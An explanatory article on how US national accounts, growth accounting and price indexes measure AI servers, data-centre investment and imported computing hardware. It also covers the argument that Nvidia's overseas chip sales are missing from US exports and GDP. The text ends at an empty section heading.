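# How national statistics should measure computing power to track AI's role in the economy

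## What national accounts and growth accounting count

National accounts are a country's statistics on its production, spending and income. Their headline figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what the economy produces in a quarter or a year. Growth accounting splits GDP growth into a part from more labour, a part from more capital, and a remainder. The American accounts go back to estimates by the economist Simon Kuznets in a 1934 report to the US Senate, and growth accounting goes back to a 1957 article by Robert Solow. Economists now use both the accounts and growth accounting to judge how much artificial intelligence adds to an economy.

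An AI server illustrates these statistics well because it falls under most of their categories over its life. It is a computer built around several AI chips, which are processors that do very many calculations in parallel, and it runs in a data centre, a building full of such machines. The example here is a server with eight chips and an illustrative price of $300,000.

### Three routes to GDP

Suppose first that everything happens in one country. A chip company makes the eight chips from scratch and sells them for $200,000 to a server maker, which assembles the machine and sells it for $300,000 to a cloud company, a firm that rents out computing. *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), the handbook of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, describes three ways to calculate GDP from these sales.

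The production route adds up each firm's value added, which is its output less its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it uses up in production. The chip company adds $200,000 and the server maker $100,000, so the total is $300,000. The spending route adds up sales to final users: household consumption, investment, government spending, and exports less imports. The only final user here is the cloud company, which spent $300,000. The income route adds up wages, taxes on production less subsidies, and the surplus left to the owners before depreciation. If the two producers paid $140,000 in wages, the surplus is $160,000 and the total is again $300,000.

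The three agree because every dollar the final buyer pays becomes somebody's income along the chain. Adding the two sales would give $500,000 and count the chips twice. This double counting is large in a real economy. According to the BEA, US firms and governments had a gross output of $29.2 trillion in 2012, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

In practice the estimates differ because they come from different surveys and tax records that arrive at different times. BEA calls the sum of spending GDP and the sum of incomes gross domestic income (GDI), and publishes the difference as the "statistical discrepancy". It generally considers the spending data more reliable, but it also publishes the average of GDP and GDI because several studies concluded that the average tracks growth better. Both measures exclude capital gains, so a rise in a chip company's share price adds nothing to either.

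GDP covers production inside a country's borders, whoever owns the producer. If a $300,000 server comes from abroad, the $300,000 counts as investment but is also subtracted as imports, so GDP rises only by what domestic firms earn from moving and selling the machine.

### Investment, intermediate inputs and the one-year rule

A server counts as final spending, although nobody consumes it, because statisticians class it as investment. Investment, or capital formation, is spending on produced assets that a firm uses in production for more than a year. The electricity that runs the server is an intermediate input because the server uses it up immediately.

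BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) applies three tests to equipment: it must have a useful life of more than a year, it must not be an integral part of a building, and a business would normally charge it to a capital account. Our server passes all three. Electrical and cooling systems that form part of the data centre fail the second, so BEA counts them under structures. BEA excludes semiconductors and computer parts for repair from investment, so an AI chip that arrives inside a new server adds to investment, while an identical chip that replaces a failed one is an intermediate input.

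The United Nations' 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA), the international manual for compiling GDP, defines a fixed asset as a produced asset that is used repeatedly or continuously in production for more than one year. The definition does not depend on how physically tough the asset is. Land is not produced, so when a cloud company buys a field for its next data centre, the price of the field does not count as investment in GDP.

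Whether a purchase is used in production for more than a year can change GDP by the full amount of the purchase. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, BEA, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator, uses it to write a custom program, and sells the program to a client for $100. Because the licence lasts less than a year, it is an intermediate input, and GDP is $100, with $25 from the AI provider and $75 from the software company.

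If the licence instead ran for three years, it would meet the test for an asset. The $25 would then count as investment alongside the client's $100, and GDP in the year of purchase would be $125, even though the code generator and the program are the same. GDP is measured before depreciation, so the extra $25 stays in it. Net domestic product, a less watched figure, subtracts depreciation, so the $25 comes off as the licence loses value over the three years.

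National accounts include assets that companies produce for their own use, which is called own-account production. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a telephone company develops an AI customer-service application with its own staff. Statisticians record $50 of research and development (R&D) and $50 of software, both as investment, and GDP rises by $100 without a sale. Because assets produced this way have no sale price, statisticians usually value them at cost. BEA began to count software as investment in 1999 and R&D only in 2013. Before 2013, it treated a company's research spending as a current expense, like its electricity.

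### Nominal and real values

All the sums so far are nominal, meaning in the prices of the day. Growth figures are usually real, meaning adjusted for price changes. Statisticians divide nominal spending by a price index, also called a deflator, to separate a change in quantity from a change in price. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods*, spending of $14 with a price index of 112 becomes $12.50 in reference-year prices.

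BEA treats an improvement in a computer's quality as an increase in quantity. Suppose next year's server costs the same $300,000 and does twice the work. With full quality adjustment, the price index would fall by half and real investment would double to $600,000 in this year's prices, even though the cloud company bought one machine each year at the same price.

Adding different products together is also difficult because their prices change at different rates. BEA gives the example of a shopper who buys 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year, for a total of $5.00. In the second year, the shopper buys 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents, for a total of $9.00. The quantity of fruit rose by 20 percent if valued at first-year prices, but by 6 percent if valued at second-year prices. Neither year's prices are a better choice than the other's, so BEA takes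 the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, which gives an increase of 12.7 percent. It then multiplies these yearly ratios together into a chain.

With chaining, the parts no longer add up to the whole. In first-year dollars, the second year's apples come to $4.00 and its oranges to $2.00, for a sum of $6.00, but chained total fruit comes to $5.64, 12.7 percent above the first year's $5.00. BEA's chained-dollar tables include a "residual" line for this kind of gap. The gap grows with distance from the reference year and is largest for products with fast-growing volumes and sharply falling prices. BEA cites computers as the leading example and warns that their chained-dollar levels overstate their importance to GDP growth. Dividing real computer investment by real GDP gives a number with no clear meaning. Shares should be calculated from nominal values, and contributions to growth should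 come from the separate tables BEA publishes for them.

### The growth accounting equation

Once the server is running it stops being a purchase and becomes a means of production, and growth accounting is the standard way to credit it for the output it helps to make. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the official American figures. BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, starts from Solow's idea that output depends on capital, labour and the state of technology, and arrives at this equation:

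output growth = (labour's share × labour growth) + (capital's share × growth of capital services) + total factor productivity growth

Output here is real GDP, or the part of it that private business produces. The shares are labour's and capital's portions of total income. Growth accounting uses them to estimate how much output would rise if a firm had 1 percent more of one input and the same amount of the other, which cannot be observed directly. This is valid if markets are competitive, so that each input earns the value of what one more unit of it adds to output, and if doubling all inputs would double output, which makes the two shares sum to one.

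Capital services are the flow of productive use that assets provide in a year. A firm pays for a server once and uses it for several years, so BLS first estimates the stock of working assets from past investment, allowing for ageing, and then weights each type of asset by its user cost, the yearly cost of using it. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that the other terms don't explain. It includes the effects of new technology, better management and economies of scale, as well as any errors in measuring the other terms.

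For example, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, capital services by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent. It puts the combined growth of the two inputs at 1.7 percent, which implies a capital share of about 0.37. Capital contributed 0.37 × 2.7, or 1.0 percentage point, and labour 0.63 × 1.1, or 0.7 points. That leaves 0.9 points for total factor productivity (TFP). BLS reports 0.8, and the difference is due to rounding.

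Because TFP is a remainder, it changes whenever another term does. If BLS had measured capital growth at 3.7 percent instead of 2.7 percent, with the same output, TFP growth would have been 0.37 percentage points lower, a reduction of nearly half from the published figure.

BLS also rearranges the equation to explain growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent in 2025. Growth in capital per hour accounted for 0.9 percentage points, changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce for 0.4, and TFP for 0.8, with the difference due to rounding. In principle, purchases of AI servers count towards capital per hour. If firms learn to get more out of the servers they already have, the gain counts as TFP growth.

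### Compute in physical units

The accounts measure the server in dollars, while engineers measure it in compute, which can mean either the capacity of chips to do calculations or the quantity of calculations done. The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second in a number format common in AI work. A server with eight H100s could do 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at full speed.

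Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. For whole data centres, they often measure electrical power instead. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt supports fewer than 100 such servers because cooling also uses power.

Some market prices are set per physical unit. Cloud companies bill AI computing by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip, or graphics processing unit (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). AI developers charge business customers per million tokens, where a token is roughly a word or part of one.

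Those developers use servers for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by running a very large amount of data through it and gradually adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file that the developer can copy at almost no cost and use for as long as the model stays competitive. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A training run uses a great deal of compute once, while inference uses a little for each request, so its total compute use grows with the number of users. The same server can do both in a single day, and the accounts record its purchase the same way in either case.

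### No line for AI

The US accounts record AI spending under several existing categories. Servers count as computers and peripheral equipment, buildings as structures, and model development as software or R&D. Highfill and colleagues at BEA do not regard AI as an asset type, though they note that work on AI leads firms to invest in several types of asset. They searched the supply and use tables, which show the products each industry makes and buys. The tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but in January 2025 they had no product category solely for AI.

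The growth accounts are no more detailed. When BLS breaks capital down by type, it groups AI servers with medical instruments and photocopiers as information processing equipment. That group contributed 0.3 percentage points to the 2.7 percent growth in capital services in 2024. With a capital share near 0.4, that comes to about 0.1 percentage points of output growth. For 2025, BLS has so far published only a preliminary capital figure, which it estimated from six broad asset classes instead of the usual 90.

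Researchers rely on proxies. Carpinelli and colleagues (January 2026) use BEA's line for investment in software and information processing equipment, including computers. Software investment is roughly three times as large as investment in computers, and much of it has no connection to AI. Company reports do not provide a narrower measure, because the largest cloud companies do not formally split their revenue between AI and conventional services. Highfill and colleagues suggest a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics on one theme, but they expect that adding the necessary questions to government surveys would take many years.

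## Data-centre investment, imported servers and chips designed at home but made abroad

When a company builds a data centre, BEA spreads the cost over several lines of GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern AI data centre costs about $4.5 million per rack, a cabinet of servers that in their example holds 72 Nvidia chips. The rack itself accounts for $3 million and counts as investment in equipment. The building ($240,000), electrical systems ($530,000) and cooling ($380,000) make up about a quarter of the total and count as investment in structures. The land ($120,000) does not count as investment, and the remaining $240,000 covers smaller items. The software that runs the data centre is a separate investment, which BEA groups with R&D under intellectual property products.

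The national totals are also weighted towards equipment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, compiles the public data series. Private investment in computers and related equipment rose from an annual rate of $148 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Data-centre construction rose from $18 billion to $58 billion over the same period. The computer figure includes ordinary office machines, so only part of it is for AI.

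Companies' reported capital expenditure is not a direct measure of US investment, because it includes land and buildings unrelated to AI, as well as spending abroad. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns a large delivery business. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than half of it in the United States.

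### Why statisticians subtract imports

An imported $300,000 server adds $300,000 to both investment and imports, so the two entries cancel out in GDP. Statisticians count the full price of every server as investment, whoever made it, and then subtract all imports in a single line to remove the foreign production included in investment and other spending.

If the buyer cancels the order, the investment and import entries both disappear and GDP does not change, so the import did not reduce American output. A server can affect GDP indirectly, for example by producing cloud services that customers pay for, but those effects appear in other lines of the accounts.

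BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) carefully calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP", but news reports are often less precise. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* says net imports of AI equipment "shaved 0.61 percentage points off growth" in late 2025. But companies' investment in computers added 0.57 points in the same quarter, and most of those computers were imported. Without the imports, nearly all of that 0.57 points would have disappeared too.

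The amounts are large enough to affect figures for the whole economy. Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios. About half of that was computer hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US server imports in the first three quarters of 2025 were almost double those in the same period of 2024 and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

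### How much growth came from the build-out

The best-known claim about AI and US growth leaves this subtraction out. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025, but it accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without those categories the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, as Fortune reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg 2025).

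The 92 percent includes imported equipment at its full price. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because shares of growth need not add up to 100 percent, and when total growth is small, several items can each appear to have driven most of it. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. By Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, household consumption contributed 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points in those quarters, about two-thirds of the average growth. Together, consumption and technology investment account for more than 150 percent of growth, and imports and other items bring the total back down.

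Lichtenberg reported that Furman thought interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom, and that other sectors would then have grown faster. Furman thought this faster growth might have made up for, very roughly, half of what the boom added, so he was not claiming that the economy would have stood still without AI.

Carpinelli and colleagues use the same broad category of technology investment but subtract technology imports. This lowers the category's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. They find contributions of 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. By this measure, technology investment accounts for a little over a quarter of growth in the first half of 2025, instead of 92 percent. They estimate the share for the first nine months at around 20 percent, although their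 rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15.

They also estimate the contribution from the production side by adding up the value added of technology industries. This gives 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 percent of growth in the half-year. The result is higher because it includes what technology firms earn from selling services as well as what companies spend on new equipment. However, it covers the whole IT sector, so it probably overstates AI's contribution.

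Soto and colleagues use a narrower set of categories: software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers. They then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers are laptops for households, which are not part of business investment, they count only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in US imports of capital and consumer goods combined. They treat exports the same way. The table shows their quarterly contributions to annualised growth, in percentage points, from the Federal Reserve's data for *The AI Buildout and the Economy*.

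| Quarter | Software | Data centres and power | Computers | Net exports of computers | Total before trade | Total after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.61 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.45 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

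The figures vary too much for a single quarter to be a reliable guide. The build-out added 0.14 points in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 in the next. Part of the variation is probably due to timing. If a server arrives in March and the buyer installs it in April, it counts as an import in the first quarter and as equipment investment in the second. GDP is still correct in both quarters because the server counts as inventory in the meantime, but the table has no column for inventories. The five-quarter average is more reliable, at 0.87 points before trade and 0.56 after it.

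Most of that 0.56 comes from software. Computers contributed an average of 0.47 points before trade and only 0.16 after it, while software contributed 0.35. Much of the software has little to do with AI, and the power category includes electrical works for factories and utilities. On the other hand, Soto and colleagues leave out networking equipment, which data centres need in large amounts. They call the method imperfect and say there is no agreed way to identify AI investment in the national accounts.

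These accounting results show which lines of GDP grew, but not how large GDP would have been without the build-out. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tries to estimate that with FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He first measures how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction rose above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75 percent of it came from abroad, with shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

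In the simulation, the build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points by the third quarter of 2026. The domestic part of the extra spending, a quarter of 1.3 percent of GDP, is also about 0.3 percent of GDP, so higher interest rates roughly offset any further spending it set off in the model. The increase in the level of GDP built up over more than two years, adding an average of a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

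The stock-market boom that accompanied the build-out mattered more than the build-out itself. When Furman adds the effect of higher share prices on spending, GDP is about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower. If data-centre spending stays at the 1.6 percent of GDP above trend that he expects by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028. If that spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be about 0.7 percent higher. Furman warns that these estimates come from only one model, and he leaves out any productivity gain from using AI.

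The simulation is a much better guide to the effect of the build-out than the 92 percent figure, but it depends heavily on the import share, as do the estimates by Carpinelli and colleagues and by Soto and colleagues. All of them treat the full price of an imported server as foreign production, although much of that price is an American chip designer's profit.

### The export that nobody records

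*The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that US investment in computers and US net imports of computers rose almost in step, to about $400 billion a year each. The national accounts therefore show the hardware boom adding roughly nothing to GDP, even though Nvidia, the company that earns the most from it, designs its chips in the United States.

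Nvidia is a factoryless producer: it designs and owns its products but pays other firms to make them. Epoch AI gives an example with invented prices. Nvidia pays foreign contractors, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, $10,000 to manufacture and package a chip. It sells the finished chip for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. The server company sells the machine to an American data-centre owner for $50,000 per chip. Foreign firms have added $20,000 of value and Nvidia has added $30,000.

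The table compares what BEA records with what it would record if it followed the chip's ownership instead of its physical movements. Epoch AI combines Nvidia's sale and its payment to contractors into a single net export of $30,000.

| Transaction | Recorded now | Recorded by ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner invests in the server | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Nvidia sells the chip to the foreign server maker | 0 | +$40,000 |
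| Nvidia pays its foreign contractors | 0 | −$10,000 |
| The finished server enters the United States | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | 0 | +$30,000 |

The price of the imported server includes Nvidia's $30,000, so subtracting imports removes that amount from GDP. This is wrong because the $30,000 was never counted as an export earlier in the chain. It is missing from exports wherever the server ends up, even if a data centre in Germany buys it and the United States records neither investment nor an import.

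GDP includes Nvidia's spending on chip design as investment in R&D. Epoch AI compares this spending to the cost of building a furniture factory. GDP would normally include both that cost and, later, the value of the furniture that customers buy. For Nvidia, it includes the design spending, which corresponds to the factory, but not the chips, which correspond to the furniture.

Epoch AI checked the export categories that might have contained the $30,000. Figures for goods exports come from customs records, which cover only goods that physically cross the US border, but Nvidia typically sells its chips while they are still abroad. US exports of computers did rise, from about $50 billion in 2023 to more than $150 billion by 2026. Epoch AI attributes most of the increase to foreign-made chips and parts that pass through the United States on their way to assembly plants in countries such as Mexico.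 They then return as finished servers, and imports of computers rose to nearly $600 billion.

Another candidate was exports of intellectual property (IP), which include licence fees that foreign companies pay for American designs. TSMC pays Nvidia no such fee, because Nvidia sends it the designs and pays it to make the chips. US exports of IP rose by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65 percent of the increase came from Ireland, Switzerland, Luxembourg and similar low-tax countries, while most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan. The increase is also too small, since Nvidia made about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026 alone.

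Exports of other services, such as cloud computing and research, do not fit because Nvidia sells a physical product, and Epoch AI found no jump in computer-related services around 2024. The last candidate was merchanting, in which a company buys goods abroad and resells them abroad in the same condition, without bringing them home. Nvidia's chips do not qualify because it buys bare pieces of silicon from TSMC and has other firms package and test them before selling them. BEA records less than $1 billion a year of net exports under merchanting.

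Epoch AI asked BEA to confirm the analysis. BEA replied that recording goods when their ownership changes is harder than recording them when they cross a border. US customs documents do not cover a contractor's foreign purchases of materials or sales from the contractor's country to a third country, and BEA said it had no other source for them. In the reply as quoted, BEA does not estimate the size of the gap, so the figures for it are Epoch AI's own.

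Taiwan adjusts its trade figures for ownership. Otherwise, Nvidia's sales to server makers would look like enormous Taiwanese exports. Taiwan's statisticians count what Nvidia pays TSMC and other Taiwanese firms, and treat Nvidia's later sale as a transaction between foreigners. This is right for Taiwan, but the United States does not record its side of these sales, so Nvidia's $30,000 is missing from every country's GDP and from world output.

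Carpinelli and colleagues had raised a similar concern in a January 2026 footnote, warning that official statistics might understate US value added if companies that make hardware abroad did not have all their US profits recorded as exports of services. Epoch AI later checked the possible categories one by one and estimated the amount.

### The international rule and American practice

The omission departs from international guidelines. When a factoryless company has a product made abroad and sells it abroad, the sale counts as an export of the company's home country under the sixth edition of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual that countries use for their trade and financial accounts. Statisticians are supposed to treat the goods as if they had entered the home country before the sale.

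BEA considered this in 2014 but said it had "no plans to introduce changes to core US economic accounts", citing the difficulty of collecting the data. Objectors had also argued to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics, that counting goods made overseas as exports would interfere with efforts to promote manufacturing in the United States. As of June 2026, BEA's manual for its international accounts still excluded goods that American firms own, process abroad and sell to foreign buyers.

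The seventh edition of the IMF's balance of payments manual, published in 2025, is firmer than the sixth. Nvidia's sales from Taiwan would count as US goods exports even if the chips did not change between purchase and sale, so the debate over merchanting would no longer matter. The United Nations updated its national accounts manual in parallel.

Epoch AI also suggests the alternative of counting the chip designer's markup as an export of IP to the country where the chips are made, since the United States is sending a design abroad. If TSMC paid Nvidia for the right to make the chips, both countries would record this export, even though the same factories would be doing the same work. Epoch AI's approach would avoid the political objection to classifying overseas production as American manufacturing. But it would break with the international manuals and require statisticians to invent a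 payment that no company makes, so the ownership rule is more realistic.

BEA adopted neither option in its 2026 annual revision. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists data from a new Census Bureau business survey, new methods for calculating real consumer spending on investment advice, legal services and software, and some table changes. It does not mention factoryless producers. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the International Economic Accounts* (2026) lists changes to the trade accounts that feed into GDP, including the treatment of stock swaps and the valuation of foreign direct investment.

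Epoch AI notes that BEA took five years to implement the previous United Nations guidelines. If it takes as long this time, published GDP will leave out most of the chip designers' overseas income until at least 2030.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates that the omission has lowered published GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in recent quarters. Nobody publishes the value of Nvidia's sales from one foreign country to another, so Epoch AI uses the company's worldwide operating income as a stand-in. It excludes one-off charges for unsold H20 chips and multiplies the result by the share of income that Nvidia books in the United States. The average for 2025 is about $30 billion a quarter.

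Furman's estimate that $840 billion is 2.5 percent of GDP implies a US GDP of about $34 trillion a year. To lower measured growth by 0.3 points, the missing income has to rise by about $100 billion in a year. The error in growth depends on this rise, not on the total missing income. If Nvidia's profits stopped growing, GDP would remain too low by the same amount each year, but GDP growth would be right again. If Nvidia's profits fell, published growth would be too high, because the accounts would leave out the fall.

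Operating income is an imperfect stand-in and can err in either direction. Some chips may enter the United States at manufacturing cost, for example when Nvidia imports them itself. If Nvidia then sells them inside the country, its margin is already in GDP and Epoch AI's estimate double-counts it. The estimate also depends on how much profit Nvidia books in the United States, which may reflect tax planning as well as where the work takes place.

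Epoch AI, however, calls its measure slightly conservative because operating income excludes what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production and shipping. The understatement is probably larger, because operating income also excludes what Nvidia pays its engineers. As with the furniture factory, R&D and chips are separate products, and GDP should include both in full, so the whole $30,000 in the example is missing, including the part that pays the engineers. Operating income is also in current dollars, while the effect on real growth depends on how statisticians split the rise in chip sales between price and quality.

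The gap arises only if a company has its product made abroad, sells it abroad after transforming it, and receives no explicit payment for its designs. Apple has its products made abroad, but it imports iPhones and sells them in the United States at a markup, which is included in GDP. When Apple sells abroad, it usually sells to its own foreign subsidiary, which returns the markup to the United States as a payment for IP. Qualcomm, AMD, Marvell and Broadcom meet the conditions to some extent, but Epoch AI found that including them barely changed the total.

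To look for similar gaps elsewhere, Epoch AI had an AI agent review all 414 of BEA's detailed industries. The agent estimated a gap of $140 billion in semiconductors and about $4 billion in all other industries combined. Epoch AI checked only a sample of these estimates and says the $4 billion figure is not reliable. The review mainly suggests that no other industry has a gap of comparable size.

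GDI, the sum of incomes, provides an independent test. It includes Nvidia's wages, taxes and US profits because these are incomes. If nothing else differed, GDI growth would exceed GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. In *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), published on September 30, BEA put GDP growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 2.2 percent and GDI growth at 2.6 percent, about the expected difference. By November, BEA had lowered the GDI figure to 2.3 percent. In the third quarter, GDP grew by 4.3 percent and GDI by 4.4 percent.

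Both differences are in the expected direction but are smaller than 0.3 points, and one revision to GDI was as large as the whole effect that Epoch AI is looking for. Comparing levels does not help either, because GDI was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026 even though it included Nvidia's income. Other errors, such as income that Americans do not report to the tax authorities, must outweigh the Nvidia gap. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. BEA's published average of GDP and GDI reduces the problem because it includes about half of the missing income.

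Epoch AI compared its 0.3-point estimate with growth of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure in August. The September revision raised that figure to 2.2 percent, mainly because of higher investment, consumer spending and government spending. This 0.7-point change was more than twice the size of the Nvidia effect. Revisions can go either way, but the Nvidia gap will lower measured growth in every year in which chip designers' foreign sales grow quickly.

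The estimate is large compared with what economists have found for the build-out itself. Adding 0.3 points a year to Soto and colleagues' average of 0.56 would raise it by about half. Furman's import share would also fall if he treated Nvidia's margin as domestic production. His simulated effect on GDP might not rise by the same amount, because shareholders' profits lead to less spending in the short run than construction workers' wages, and he already counts some of the effect through share prices.

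Epoch AI's projection deserves much less weight. It extends the exponential growth of Nvidia's operating income and estimates that measured GDP growth could be too low by 1.78 percentage points at the end of 2028. In a $34 trillion economy, Nvidia's US operating income would have to be rising by about $600 billion a year, five times everything it earned in the United States in 2025. Some such growth is possible if spending on AI chips keeps multiplying, but the projection does not estimate how much data-centre owners could afford to buy or whether competitors would reduce Nvidia's margins.

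### Goldman Sachs's explanation

In March 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs offered another reason for AI's small effect on GDP. They wrote that BEA's methods might understate AI-related investment by around $100 billion, according to an excerpt from their note on Slashdot, a technology news site. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, describes a fuller version from September 2025. The bank's Elsie Peng, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion, a gap of $115 billion.

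Their explanation is that BEA treats chips as intermediate inputs, so a chip enters GDP only when someone buys a finished product that contains it. This describes the accounts accurately but does not explain a gap, because when a cloud company buys a server, the price includes the chips and the whole price counts as investment. A delay between the sale of the chip and the sale of the server does not explain a gap either, because unsold chips and servers count as additions to inventories.

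A narrower version of the argument could be right for cloud companies that buy chips directly and build their own servers. BEA does not count loose chips as investment, so if it does not separately estimate the value of those servers, investment will be too low. If the chips were imported, BEA will still subtract them in calculating GDP, which will be too low by their full price. Carpinelli and colleagues list a misclassification of this kind as a possible problem, but nobody has measured how common it is.

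The evidence suggests that misrecording AI servers as intermediate inputs is not the main problem. If BEA were doing this on a large scale, investment in computers would have fallen well behind imports of computers, but Epoch AI found that the two rose nearly together. Its comparison covers finished computers and not loose chips, so a smaller error could still exist.

Goldman's $115 billion is close to the roughly $120 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Goldman's economists started from company revenues and subtracted price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment produced abroad. Those foreign sales appear to include Nvidia's sales to foreign server makers, the same sales that Epoch AI says are missing from exports.

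Epoch AI's account is the stronger of the two because it identifies a specific type of transaction that the international manuals classify as an export, and BEA acknowledges that it lacks the data to record such transactions. The size of the error is uncertain, but published US growth will be too low as long as chip designers' sales abroad keep rising.

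## Price indexes for computing equipment

Suppose a cloud company paid $300,000 for a server last year and pays $400,000 for this year's model. If the new server does twice the work, the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by a third. If it does the same amount of work, the price has risen by a third and real investment has not grown. The statistician who compiles the price index has to choose one of these readings or a point between them.

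The choice of price index can matter more than the spending figures. Suppose spending on servers rises by 50 percent in a year. Real investment grows by 53 percent (1.50 ÷ 0.98 − 1) if the price index falls by 2 percent, and by 114 percent (1.50 ÷ 0.70 − 1) if it falls by 30 percent.

### Matched-model indexes

The usual method is a matched-model index, which averages the price changes of models on sale in both periods being compared. Because each model stays the same, these price changes don't reflect differences in quality.

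A new model has no earlier price, so the index reflects its improvement over the old model only if the old model's price falls. If a new $300,000 server does twice the work of last year's model, which sold for the same price, and sellers compete, the old model's price drops to about $150,000 and the index correctly falls by half. Federal Reserve staff (2026) describe the same mechanism for software, where discounts on existing versions bring the quality of new versions into the index, and note that it relies on market competition. If the seller instead keeps the old server at $300,000 until withdrawing it, the index does not change, and the accounts record half the real investment that took place.

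When a new model replaces an old one, statisticians can adjust for the value of the parts that changed. For personal computers in the consumer price index, BLS keeps a monthly database of prices for five attributes: processor, memory, storage, video card and monitor size. If a server's price rose from $300,000 to $340,000 and the new model had $25,000 of extra memory, this method would count the remaining $15,000, or 5 percent, as a price increase. The method's weakness is that it measures quality by the price of parts. If a new processor runs twice as fast as the old one but sells for the same price, the adjustment is zero.

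### Hedonic indexes

A hedonic index compares different models by estimating what buyers pay for performance. The statistician pools the models on sale in two years and fits an equation to their prices:

log price = constant + b × log performance + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first) + error

The coefficient b measures how much more a buyer pays for a faster chip in the same year. The coefficient d is the change in log price between the years with performance held constant, so the index changes by e^d − 1.

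Suppose a chip with a benchmark score of 100 sells for $1,000 in the first year and one with a score of 200 sells for $2,000. In the second year the maker launches chips with scores of 200 and 400 at $1,400 and $2,800. The equation fits these four prices exactly with b = 1 and d = −0.357, a price fall of 30 percent. If the maker left the old 200-point chip on its price list at $2,000, a matched-model index would show no change.

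Hedonic estimates need many prices and good measures of quality, and even a large dataset may not produce reliable results. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, describe how BEA tried the method on custom software, using a database of more than 8,000 projects. Early results showed prices falling by 10 to 25 percent a year, while the published index rose by about 1 percent. BEA tested dozens of models, found the results too volatile to trust, and instead made a small productivity adjustment to its existing index.

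### The Intel case

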